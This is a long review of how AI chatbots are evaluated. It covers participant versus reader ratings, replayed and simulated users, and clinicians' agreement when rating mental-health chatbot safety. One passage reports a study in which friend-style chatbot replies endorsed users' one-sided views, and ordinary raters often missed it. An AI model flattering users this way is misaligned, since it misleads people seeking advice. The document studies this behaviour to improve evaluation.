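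Emotion is also hard to read from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labelled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, and six readers also labelled each post. Kappa between the writer's label and the readers' majority label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better. Chatbot conversations may be easier to read than posts because the replies give clues, or harder if people write less carefully to a machine than to an audience.

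A transcript usually doesn't show how much effort the user made or how long they waited. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and readers' scores were at least two grades apart, and the user had given the lower score in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful (eight conversations), followed by replies that took too much effort to search through (three). Two users complained that the assistant was slow. A reader gets every reply at once and doesn't need the answer, so they are less affected by replies that are too long or too thin.

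Hindsight can raise or lower a reader's scores. A reader who has seen the user come back to complain knows that the earlier reply was wrong, which a participant rating it as it arrives does not yet know. A reader who knows that the chatbot recovered may also forgive an early mistake that nearly made the user give up. Researchers can reduce this difference by having participants and readers rate after seeing the same amount of the conversation. In Chu and colleagues' study, users rated after the conversation ended, so readers also saw all of it before scoring any reply.

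### Which judgments belong to whom

A reader can judge well whether a chatbot contradicted itself, since both statements are on the page. In the study of four evaluator groups, the students and crowdworkers who read the conversations produced the most similar comparisons between chatbots on consistency. The researchers suggest that outsiders are less emotionally attached to the conversation. Similar results don't prove that either group was right, but a third person can check for a contradiction. Readers can also check for factual errors if they have the time and knowledge to look things up.

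For judging risks, training matters more than taking part. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. Friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view of events more often than therapist-style replies did, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Ordinary raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they rated the styles as similarly helpful. These ordinary raters read single replies. The person whose side the chatbot has taken probably has even less reason to object, but the study did not test that.

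Comparing a record of the outcome with the user's request is a better way to tell whether an agent completed a task than asking a reader or a participant. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated users believed that 56% of failed actions had succeeded. After they saw what had changed on the website, this fell to 27%. In many of the remaining cases, the user may have asked the agent to stop before the last step, which the official check counted as failure.

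Participants are the better source on whether they felt understood, how much effort the conversation took, and whether the answer was useful for their purpose. But most people don't leave a rating. Only 6% of the contacts in Hong and Potteiger's data had one. GPT-4.1 estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for these contacts and 2.91 for the rest. The researchers had nothing to check the second figure against, but it suggests that voluntary ratings may leave out many of the unhappier customers. Reading a random sample of all conversations would avoid that bias but would rely on someone else's impression.

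### Low agreement on conversations, similar rankings of chatbots

Participants and readers can disagree about most conversations and still rank chatbots alike. The study of four evaluator groups compared how far apart each group rated each pair of chatbots. For ratings on a scale, the size of this gap usually differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations between groups, except that developers saw larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. The paper also cites a comparison of 15 Alexa Prize chatbots in which average scores from users and from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93.

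Participants and readers can agree weakly on single conversations but closely on each chatbot's average score, because averaging reduces the effect of differences between individual conversations and raters. Suppose a participant's and a reader's scores for one conversation correlate at 0.25, with differences between chatbots contributing 0.05 (5% of the total variance in scores) and differences between conversations with the same chatbot contributing 0.20. Averaged over 100 conversations per chatbot, with new raters for each conversation, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.87. Over 400 conversations, the correlation would be 0.96.

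Averaging doesn't help, however, with tastes that favour a particular chatbot. Suppose readers as a group like polished replies more than participants do, so that the two groups share only 0.03 of the 0.05. The correlation for single conversations could still be 0.25, but the correlation between averages could not exceed 0.60, however many conversations the researchers collected. This might happen with Chi and colleagues' replies, since the friend and the therapist would be close together in a ranking by helpfulness but not in one by endorsement.

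Therefore, if readers and participants ranked old chatbots similarly, that is only limited evidence that they will rank new ones similarly. A discrepancy of 0.2 standard deviations between their ratings won't change the order when one chatbot is far better than another, but it could reverse the order of two good chatbots that differ by 0.1 standard deviations.

### A study that could settle the question

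No published study seems to compare participants and readers in a way that separates the effect of taking part from ordinary disagreement, missing information and noise. One design could do it:

1. Before each conversation, participants write down what they want from it. Afterwards, they rate several qualities, some about the replies and some about their own experience.
2. The same people also read and rate conversations that other participants held, so that any difference between the roles can't come from recruiting different kinds of people.
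3. Each conversation gets at least two readers who see only the transcript, and two who also see the participant's note.
4. Several weeks later, participants rate their own transcripts again, and readers rate some of theirs again.

The main comparison is between the participant-reader correlation and the reader-reader correlation. If taking part doesn't change how people judge, the two should be equal. If the participant-reader correlation is lower and the note removes the difference, the readers lacked information. If the difference remains, the two roles probably lead people to judge differently, unless the repeated ratings show that participants are less consistent than readers.

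The study would need roughly 1,000 conversations to detect a gap of 0.10 between two correlations of around 0.25. With 400, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. A hundred people could hold ten conversations each, spread over ten current models, including some close rivals, so that researchers could also check whether participants and readers rank the models the same way on each quality. Four readers per conversation would make 4,000 readings. ABC-Eval's readers needed three minutes or less to score a whole conversation, and at that rate the reading would take at most 200 hours.

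## Can a replayed or simulated conversation stand in for a live one?

Live conversations are expensive and no two are the same, so researchers often fix part of each conversation in advance. They give every model the same history, the same user messages, or at least the same kind of user. This makes results easier to compare but changes what the scores measure.

### One conversation, four methods

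Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that she wants to return a jacket. The chatbot asks whether she means the green one from last week, and she answers, "Yes, that one." It offers a refund or an exchange. She chooses the refund and adds that a courier has to collect the jacket before she flies out on Friday. Researchers want to test a new model on a recording of this conversation.

They could keep the whole history fixed. The new model receives everything up to the customer's last message, including the old chatbot's replies, and writes only the next reply. Every model then answers the same request, but none has to find out which jacket the customer means.

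Researchers could replay a customer's recorded messages one at a time and let the new model write all the replies. This works until the new model says something different from the original. Suppose the customer's next recorded message is "Yes, that one." If the new model has just asked for an order number, the message makes no sense, which is easy to spot in a transcript. If the model has asked whether she means the blue jacket, the message seems to fit, but she was originally confirming a different jacket, so the wrong one is sent back. That error is harder to spot because the conversation still reads normally.

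A script uses messages that make sense after almost any reply. For example, a customer says first that she wants to return a jacket, then that it is the green one from last week, and finally that she wants a refund and a collection before Friday. But she can't answer a question that the script's writer didn't foresee, so a model that needs the order number can't continue.

The last option is a simulated user, as in *EVA-Bench* and SIM-VAIL. A language model plays the customer, using the real customer's goal and the facts of the case. It gives the order number if the chatbot asks for it and corrects the chatbot if it has the wrong jacket. The conversation can therefore change in response to what the new model says. However, the simulated customer may be more patient and forthcoming than the real one was.

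### Starting from a finished history

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests voice assistants on fixed conversation histories. Forty-seven people recorded 452 conversations, talking to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it made the kind of mistake being tested. Each model under test receives the conversation up to that point and gives one reply, which a model judge checks against a list of yes/no requirements.

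The researchers rejected turn-by-turn replay because of what they call conversation drift. Once an early reply differs from the recorded one, the later recorded messages and the requirements written for them may no longer fit.

Their method also has drawbacks. The test is made partly from failures by GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably lowered those two models' scores relative to the others. The test also covers "self coherence", which means not contradicting a model's own earlier statements without good reason. Because the conversation history is fixed, most models must instead be consistent with a different model's statements, which may be easier or harder than being consistent with their own.

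A good conversation history can also inflate a model's scores. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of agents that operate software, supplies earlier turns that human annotators wrote. The paper warns that a model can copy the style of those turns and learn from them which actions go together, so it scores higher later in the conversation.

### What a replay can isolate

Replay is more convincing for studying how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks from Laban and Hayashi's study, in which a simulated user gives the instructions in pieces. They kept the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

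A shorter history could have caused the improvement, so the researchers also tried filler as long as the original replies. In 264 conversations, the short and long filler raised average scores by almost the same amount, 0.069 and 0.068, so length doesn't explain the gain. The effect varied widely, however, and the edit lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scores by 0.149 and scores on coding tasks by 0.133.

The study can't show what would have happened if the assistant had given different replies, because the user might then have written something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their causal claims to the recorded user messages. Their tasks also suit replay unusually well, because the next piece of an instruction still makes sense when the assistant's previous reply is replaced with "Acknowledged". If a user were choosing a jacket, "Yes, that one" would no longer identify which jacket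 they meant after the same replacement.

The researchers also edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version of the task. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the result. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked conversations with poor results and tried about six edits on each. If rerunning the model without an edit had a 15% chance of improving the score, six independent reruns would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even at temperature zero.

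### When a script is good enough

Scripted user messages can work if their writers allow for different replies from the assistant. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), a language model checked 750 scripted user messages against the replies before them and flagged 55 as odd. The first author reviewed these and judged that none was jarring enough to affect the conversation. In one case, the assistant had declined to help plan a trip because of warning signs in the user's first message, and the user later asked for help with the trip again, as real users also do.

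Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, make a stronger case for scripts. They tested AI interpreters between pairs of speakers, using either a fixed transcript or two simulated speakers who reacted to each other. Scores differed significantly in only four of 12 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that the script captures most of what live simulation measures at much lower cost.

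That conclusion may not extend to chatbots. An interpreter passes on what other people say, so it has less influence over the next message than an assistant that asks its own questions. All four significant differences were also in the same direction, with higher scores in the simulated conversations.

### The same 200 cases, run four ways

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the four methods. Its benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of requirements that build up over a conversation. In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees plans a small partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily deliveries, catering and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to say that the bakery can't do all this.

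To simulate the user, a language model first reads the assistant's last reply. Fixed rules then decide what the user should do next, such as supply a fact or correct a mistake, and a language model writes the user's message. The researchers compared this simulated user with the three other methods on 200 matched cases.

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed history, only the last reply judged | 32.5% |
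| Replayed user messages | 35.0% |
| Simulated user who responds | 36.5% |
| Script that discloses set facts at each turn | 43.5% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the script was easiest because it stated every fact in full at the planned moment, while the simulated user sometimes paraphrased facts or left them out. The 7-point gap is 14 of the 200 cases, and it would be clearly larger than chance would explain only if the two methods gave different verdicts on fewer than about 50 cases.

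The methods aren't interchangeable, even though the first three pass rates are close. The researchers took pairs of models where one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each with its own simulated user. They then gave one model the user messages recorded in the other's conversation, or the whole history of that conversation.

| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when a model reused its own conversation |
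|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other model's whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a reused conversation reflects the model that produced it. If the user corrected the original model, the replay sends the same correction to a new model even if it made no mistake. A new model given the whole history also inherits any bad plan the original model had already accepted. Verdicts can change from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and these changes can cancel out in an average, so pass rates can be similar even when many individual verdicts differ.

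The size of the effect is less certain. Since the two models' verdicts always differed at the start, any change counts as a move towards the other model's verdict. Reusing a model's own conversation doesn't show how often a fresh conversation with that model would have changed the verdict. In Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy test, fresh runs changed the verdict in 29% of pairs. If the figure were similar here, roughly half of the changes could come from using a different conversation, regardless of which model produced it. The percentages also appear to be based on only 48 pairs in each direction, so each is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

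### How closely simulated users match real ones

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people on two tasks, getting help with a maths problem and writing a document. 107 online workers held 909 conversations with nine models and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. For each conversation, GPT-4o then played the same person in a new conversation with the same model and rated the result. The best simulators worked from a profile of the person that included habits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification.

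The table gives rank correlations between the simulated and human ratings for the profile that worked best on each task.

| What the researchers compared | Maths | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups, each one model at one difficulty or with one type of document | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Averages for the nine models | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle row and describe simulation as a practical alternative to human evaluation at under 3% of the cost. But with 27 groups, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.89.

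The nine averages that gave 0.37 for documents have an ordinary correlation of 0.93. People rated two of the models clearly lower than the rest, and the other seven averaged between 8.45 and 8.82. The simulated users identified the two weak models but didn't reproduce the order of the good ones. With only 51 conversations per model, that order may have been mostly chance in the human ratings.

The low correlations for single conversations should also be compared with how much people's ratings differ from each other. Among 186 pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart. The figure was 56% for 34 pairs who worked on the same maths problem, and in 35% of those pairs only one person reached the right answer. A simulated user can hardly predict one person's rating closely when two people's ratings often differ this much.

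Some of the mismatch comes from the model judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group-level correlation with people was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the real conversations with simulated ones lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, so simulation reduced the correlation more on the document task.

The profiles may make these results look better than they would be for a new assistant. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation the simulator would later imitate, and the profiles included traits such as emotional expression and confidence. A person frustrated by a poor assistant could get a profile that describes a frustrated user, which hints at their rating.

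### Too easy a customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

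Simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than people did. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. The people were role-playing, so real customers might differ even more from simulated ones. The main comparison used only one agent, so it shows that simulated users can inflate success rates, but not that using them would put several agents in the wrong order.

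The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate moved from 67% to 76%. They also ran 18 retail tasks with people, choosing the tasks so that success with a simulated user averaged 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore close to the result for Standard American English speakers but overstated success with African American Vernacular English speakers by more than 10 points.

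### Testing the simulated user first

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a user simulator as part of the measuring apparatus. On this view, researchers should test the simulator before using it to test anything else.

Luo and Gao (2026) propose rules for this in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, based on their work at Meta. They use an adaptive form of replay in which the simulated user has to raise everything the original user wanted and nothing else. The simulated user answers a question only if the original user's information contains the answer, and it rewords a recorded message only as much as the new conversation requires. In the jacket example, "Yes, that one" would become "No, the green one" if the new model had asked about the blue jacket.

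Before release, Luo and Gao check four things:

- whether the simulator keeps to the original user's requests
- whether it stays in character
- whether its messages are understandable
- whether repeated runs with an unchanged agent give stable results

The researchers use people's preference for the simulated conversation over an exact replay only as an extra check, because a natural-sounding conversation can still leave out a request. They don't assume that a simulator that passes is equivalent to real users.

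Other tests compare simulators with real conversations. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has a simulator take over 150 real sessions partway through, then compares its messages with what the user wrote next. It scores wording, style and feedback separately, since a simulator can sound like a user without behaving like one. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the best simulator scored 88% for covering what the user was supposed to bring up and passed as natural in 72% of conversations. Real conversations scored 96% and 100% on the same two measures, respectively.

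Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but an overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *ConvApparel* (2026) tested simulated shoppers and found that those built with real conversation data did better than those given only instructions, though all still differed noticeably from people.

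Tighter control helps a simulator stick to the test. In 40 *TurnFlow* scenarios, the rule-based user delivered the intended test intact 35 times. A language model that was given the full scenario and chose its own messages did so only three times, often because it ended the conversation before the crucial question. Switching the language model behind the rule-based user changed pass rates by at most 4 points and did not change the ranking of four assistants. But the rules stayed the same throughout, so this is weak evidence about simulators that work differently. Real people also end conversations early, and a simulator that never does so will miss what happens in those cases.

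Using several simulators is a useful further check. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on conversations with simulated users and then tested them with people. An assistant trained with a more realistic simulator did better with people than one trained with a role-playing model, and tests with simulators not used in training showed the same gap. But simulators can share faults, such as being too polite, that agreement among them wouldn't reveal.

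### More stable scores, fewer kinds of conversation

Holding more of a conversation constant can raise agreement even if neither the raters nor the systems improve. With the invented variances from the budget example, agreement would be 0.20 between two people who each had their own chat with the same system on the same scenario.

Suppose 0.30 of the conversation variance of 0.40 comes from differences in the earlier turns, and the researchers now start every run from the same history. Conversation variance in live use would still be 0.40, but measured agreement rises. If the shared history helps or hurts every system equally, agreement rises to 0.30/1.17, or 0.26. If it suits some systems better than others, agreement rises to 0.60/1.47, or 0.41, because the advantage repeats in every run and looks like a real difference in quality.

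A simulated user can hide differences between people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, when GPT-4o played the customer, the success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three runs. When real people played the customer, the rate differed by 11 points between speakers of two dialects.

| Method | Claim it can support | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | One model continues better than another from this point | Whether the model would have reached this point, or recovered from its own mistakes |
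| Replayed user messages | Changing the earlier replies changes the final answer, if the user's messages stay the same | How the user would have reacted to the change |
| Script with set disclosures | The model can use facts that arrive in this order | Users who forget facts, or react to what the model says |
| Simulated user | One model does better than another with this simulator over a whole conversation | Success rates with real people, and differences between groups of users |
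| Live user | How the model does with people like these, on tasks like these | Why two conversations turned out differently |

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. The set can't be too small, because reliably detecting a gap like the one between 63.6% and 77.8% takes about 160 conversations with people and as many with simulated users. A gap of 5 points would take about 1,300 of each.

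## Can training and a better rubric make raters agree?

Researchers can also try to raise agreement by training raters together and giving them a more exact rubric (a written guide to what each score means). Clinicians' ratings of mental-health conversations are a good test of whether this works, because a wrong rating could hide a dangerous chatbot and recent studies report agreement ranging from near chance to 0.77. These studies suggest that exact rules help a lot, but the effect of training is less clear.

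### Two rounds of VERA-MH

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and a model judge scores the whole conversation against a rubric. The test's developers at Spring Health, a mental-health company, also have clinicians rate some of the conversations.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early round in which at least three of 15 licensed clinicians rated each conversation. They rated five qualities, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk, as best practice, neutral, missed opportunity, actively damaging or not relevant. The paper reports 75 rated conversations, but its counts fit 75 completed reviews, which would mean at most 25 different conversations.

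Two clinicians gave the same rating only 43% of the time, even though the researchers counted "neutral" and "missed opportunity" as a match. Agreement ranged from 36% for taking appropriate action to 48% for detecting risk. If the clinicians had rated at random, using each rating as often as they actually did, they would have matched about 37% to 44% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore between about 0 and 0.1.

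Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and unclear differences between the ratings, and changed both. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report the next round. Six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 new simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with three clinicians for each. The main changes were:

- The rubric now had four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant.
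- Clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items and instructions for each. The most serious failure they found decided the rating for that quality.
- They trained and practised beforehand. After every 30 conversations, the researchers calculated agreement and gave general feedback.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of clinicians now gave the same rating 83% of the time, compared with about 28% expected by chance. The remaining 17% is the figure to compare with the first round's 57%. The paper reports 25% disagreement because it counts every case in which any of the three clinicians differed.

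In 27.5% of the remaining mismatched pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The rule about serious failures makes this possible. Suppose a chatbot responds warmly and urges the user to call a friend, but doesn't name a crisis line. A clinician who thinks the danger required a crisis line has to choose "high potential for harm", while one who thinks it didn't can choose "best practice". Clinicians had particular trouble agreeing on how well chatbots guided users to human care, where Bentley and colleagues report 34% disagreement. They acknowledge that one item can produce opposite ratings.

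### Was it the training or the form?

Almost everything changed between the two rounds, including the raters and the conversations, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement. The later study does contain some clues.

The check-ins probably didn't raise agreement. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Feedback may still have stopped the clinicians from drifting further apart. Each batch also tested a different chatbot, so some batches may have been harder to rate.

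The model judges are better evidence that the form mattered. GPT-4o received each conversation with the same items and instructions as the clinicians, but no training session. Including it as an extra rater left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.76. Three other models agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings at 0.77 to 0.82. In the first round, the judge had matched individual clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the quality being rated. Better models may explain part of that improvement. Giving clinicians the form without the training session would be a more direct test.

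The conversations may also have been easier to tell apart in the second round. Clinicians called the chatbot's behaviour actively damaging in 7% of ratings in the first round, and gave "high potential for harm" in 24% of ratings in the second. More obvious failures would raise agreement even if nobody rated more carefully. But the percentage may also have risen because the new definitions were stricter.

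The alpha of 0.77 also combines five qualities on which chatbots fail at very different rates, which can inflate chance-corrected agreement, as with Sobowale and Humphrey's questionnaire. GPT-4o rated half of the conversations as having high potential for harm on confirming risk, and none on holding a supportive conversation. If the clinicians' ratings followed the same pattern, correcting for chance within each quality would lower alpha to about 0.73 or less, still far above the first round.

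### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, agreement stayed low despite training. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. They then scored 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health, rating each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

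ICC(2,1), which counts differences in how harshly raters score as error, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and role, and highest for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to only 0.22–0.56.

The paper emphasises suicide and self-harm as the topic on which the psychiatrists differed most, but they disagreed slightly more about replies on hallucinations. Their scores for replies about suicide were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

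The rubric for boundaries left unclear how much a missing disclaimer should lower a score. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high scores only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Under the rubric, a 2 meant no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that recommended a professional but had no disclaimer partly fit both descriptions.

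Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, but the ICC was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists put the replies in weakly similar orders. The paper interprets the negative alpha as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low, but a large, constant difference in severity can also make alpha negative when the same people score every reply.

The interviews also revealed broader differences in clinical philosophy. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the user to seek help, and the third whether it took the user's culture into account. The paper concludes that these differences are principled and that more calibration could not resolve them.

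That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The psychiatrists explained their approaches after they had finished scoring, and nobody scored the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. The paper also reports its harm results backwards. It describes the third psychiatrist as seeing the most harm, but 5 on the scale means no foreseeable harm, and that psychiatrist's scores of 4.7 and 4.8 were the most favourable of the three.

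Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how the profession divides. Each philosophy had one representative, so researchers can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person's habits. The study does show that three qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much about single replies. A study of the profession would need many psychiatrists from several traditions who stated their approach before they began rating. Researchers could then test whether those who shared an approach agreed more with each other than with the rest. Multi-turn conversations would need a separate test because they give raters more context but also more to disagree about.

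### Ten clinicians and 22 criteria

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians helped write and refine 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review. Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations in calibration rounds of 10 and 20, with three clinicians per conversation. They decided whether each criterion applied and, if it did, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

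Alpha was 0.55, but the ratings came from the calibration rounds, so it doesn't show how well the clinicians agreed afterwards. The paper also gives no separate figures for the two rounds, so readers can't tell whether agreement improved from the first to the second.

In 46 of 658 cases, or 7%, no two clinicians gave the same answer. In the later VERA-MH study, which also had four possible ratings and three raters, this happened in 1 of 450 cases. The SAFE-Teen clinicians found it hard to distinguish "partly met" from a complete failure. They also disagreed about how to balance asking a teenager about possible risks against raising worries the teenager hadn't mentioned.

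Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions, and cite the psychiatrist study in support. They didn't test this explanation, and a rubric with several ratings that are hard to tell apart could produce the same disagreement.

### Comparing the designs

In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) rated ten-message conversations between therapy chatbots and simulated patients. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established scale for judging therapists, which has 11 skills scored from 0 to 6.

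| Study | What clinicians read | Ratings | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | Whole conversations | Five categories, not clearly separated | Limited training | 43% of pairs matched |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations | Four categories, decided by specific items | Training, practice and check-ins | alpha 0.77 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Single replies | Scores from 1 to 5, with descriptions | A 90-minute session | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
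| Mock and colleagues | Whole conversations | Four categories for each of 22 criteria | Ratings taken during calibration | alpha 0.55 |
| Huang and colleagues | Whole conversations | Scores from 0 to 6, with descriptions | Shared training videos and discussion | alpha 0.23 to 0.72 |

Using categories instead of a scale doesn't explain the differences. SAFE-Teen's categories produced an alpha of 0.55, not much higher than the average of 0.50 across the 11 skills on TherapyGym's seven-point scale. Merging the psychiatrists' five scores into low, middle and high wouldn't have helped with boundaries either, because a 2 and a 4 would still be in different groups.

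Seeing the whole conversation probably helps raters agree. One psychiatrist who rated single exchanges had to picture the person receiving each reply, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The doctors in SIM-VAIL also rated single exchanges, and their ICC was only 0.31. But context alone isn't enough, since the first VERA-MH clinicians read whole conversations and still agreed barely more than chance.

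Raters can still disagree after training. TherapyGym's two raters had both studied CBT formally and had discussed the meaning of the scores before starting, yet their average alpha was 0.50. Agreement is also modest when people use this scale to rate human therapists. Huang and colleagues cite a 1986 study that found a reliability of 0.59.

Some qualities are easier to judge than others. TherapyGym's raters reached an agreement of 0.70 on whether the chatbot set homework, but only 0.23 on guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions. The psychiatrists, however, agreed least about boundaries. A disclaimer is easy to see, but raters can still disagree about whether the chatbot needed to give one.

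A decision rule can settle that question. Under VERA-MH's rubric, a chatbot is suboptimal on boundaries if it doesn't tell or remind users that it is an AI. With that rule, the strict and lenient psychiatrists could have given the same rating without changing their opinions. A rule also helps with rating indeterminacy, where one rater would accept either of two answers. Exact rules are therefore the most likely explanation for VERA-MH's high agreement, although the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

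The replies may partly explain the psychiatrists' low agreement. Average scores for potential harm ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so most replies probably seemed fairly safe and differed less than those in VERA-MH, where clinicians often used three of the four ratings.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to the old or new rubric, with or without training, and have everyone rate the same conversations. Half the clinicians could see the full conversation and half only the chatbot's last reply, with questions limited to that reply. This would show how much each change contributed, and whether training helps more when the rules are vague.

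### A rule that everyone follows

VERA-MH's alpha of 0.77 shows that trained clinicians can apply its rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. Bentley and colleagues note that there are no universal guidelines on what a chatbot must do about suicide risk. They reasonably based the rubric on research, clinical guidelines, and advice from experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

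One of the psychiatrists worried about replies that are technically safe but so cold that the user leaves and never tries again. If such replies are common, a rubric that rewarded only disclaimers and crisis numbers could produce excellent agreement between raters while favouring the worse chatbot. VERA-MH reduces this risk by also rating how supportive the conversation is. Researchers would still need evidence about what users did afterwards to find out whether its ratings identify chatbots that help people.

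All six clinicians in the later VERA-MH study worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared culture and shared policies may have inflated agreement. Other clinics might train their staff to different standards. If a user says they can't see the point any more, one clinic might want the chatbot to ask directly about suicide straight away, while another might want it to explore the feeling first. Raters within each clinic could reach an alpha of 0.77, and the two clinics could still rate many of the same conversations differently.

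A chatbot's result would then depend heavily on which clinic rated it. Wong and colleagues' raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur disagreed in the same way about which faces showed contentment. Bentley and colleagues say future work should include outside clinicians.

High overall agreement can also hide errors on the ratings that matter most. The four VERA-MH judges agreed well with the clinicians' majority overall, but identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that the majority had rated as having high potential for harm. A developer using one of these judges to decide whether a chatbot is safe would need to know how many dangerous responses the judge misses.

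### Dropping the qualities people disagree about

Researchers can also raise reported agreement by removing the qualities on which raters agree least. TherapyGym's two practitioners, both co-authors, each rated roughly 23 of the 116 conversations to measure agreement. The researchers then dropped two of the 11 skills, guided discovery (alpha 0.23) and the application of CBT techniques (0.35).

The researchers removed two skills, guided discovery and CBT techniques, because they were using a model judge's scores to train a therapy chatbot, and a chatbot can't learn much from a score whose meaning experts can't agree on. But removing them raises average alpha from 0.50 to 0.54 even though no rating has changed. It also changes what the total score measures, since both skills are central to this kind of therapy.

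Part of the increase may be luck. With only about 23 conversations, each alpha could easily be off by 0.15. If all 11 skills had a true alpha of 0.50 and independent errors of that size, dropping the two lowest would still raise the average to about 0.54. With new conversations, different skills might have the lowest alphas, and the nine kept here might average closer to 0.50. Interpersonal effectiveness, with an alpha of 0.37, barely passed the 0.35 cutoff.

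The choice of statistic also mattered. Huang and colleagues mainly wanted scores that ranked conversations correctly, and the practitioners' rank correlation on guided discovery was 0.54, higher than on three of the retained skills. The low alpha may therefore reflect differences in how severely the practitioners scored, which more calibration might have reduced, rather than confusion about the skill.

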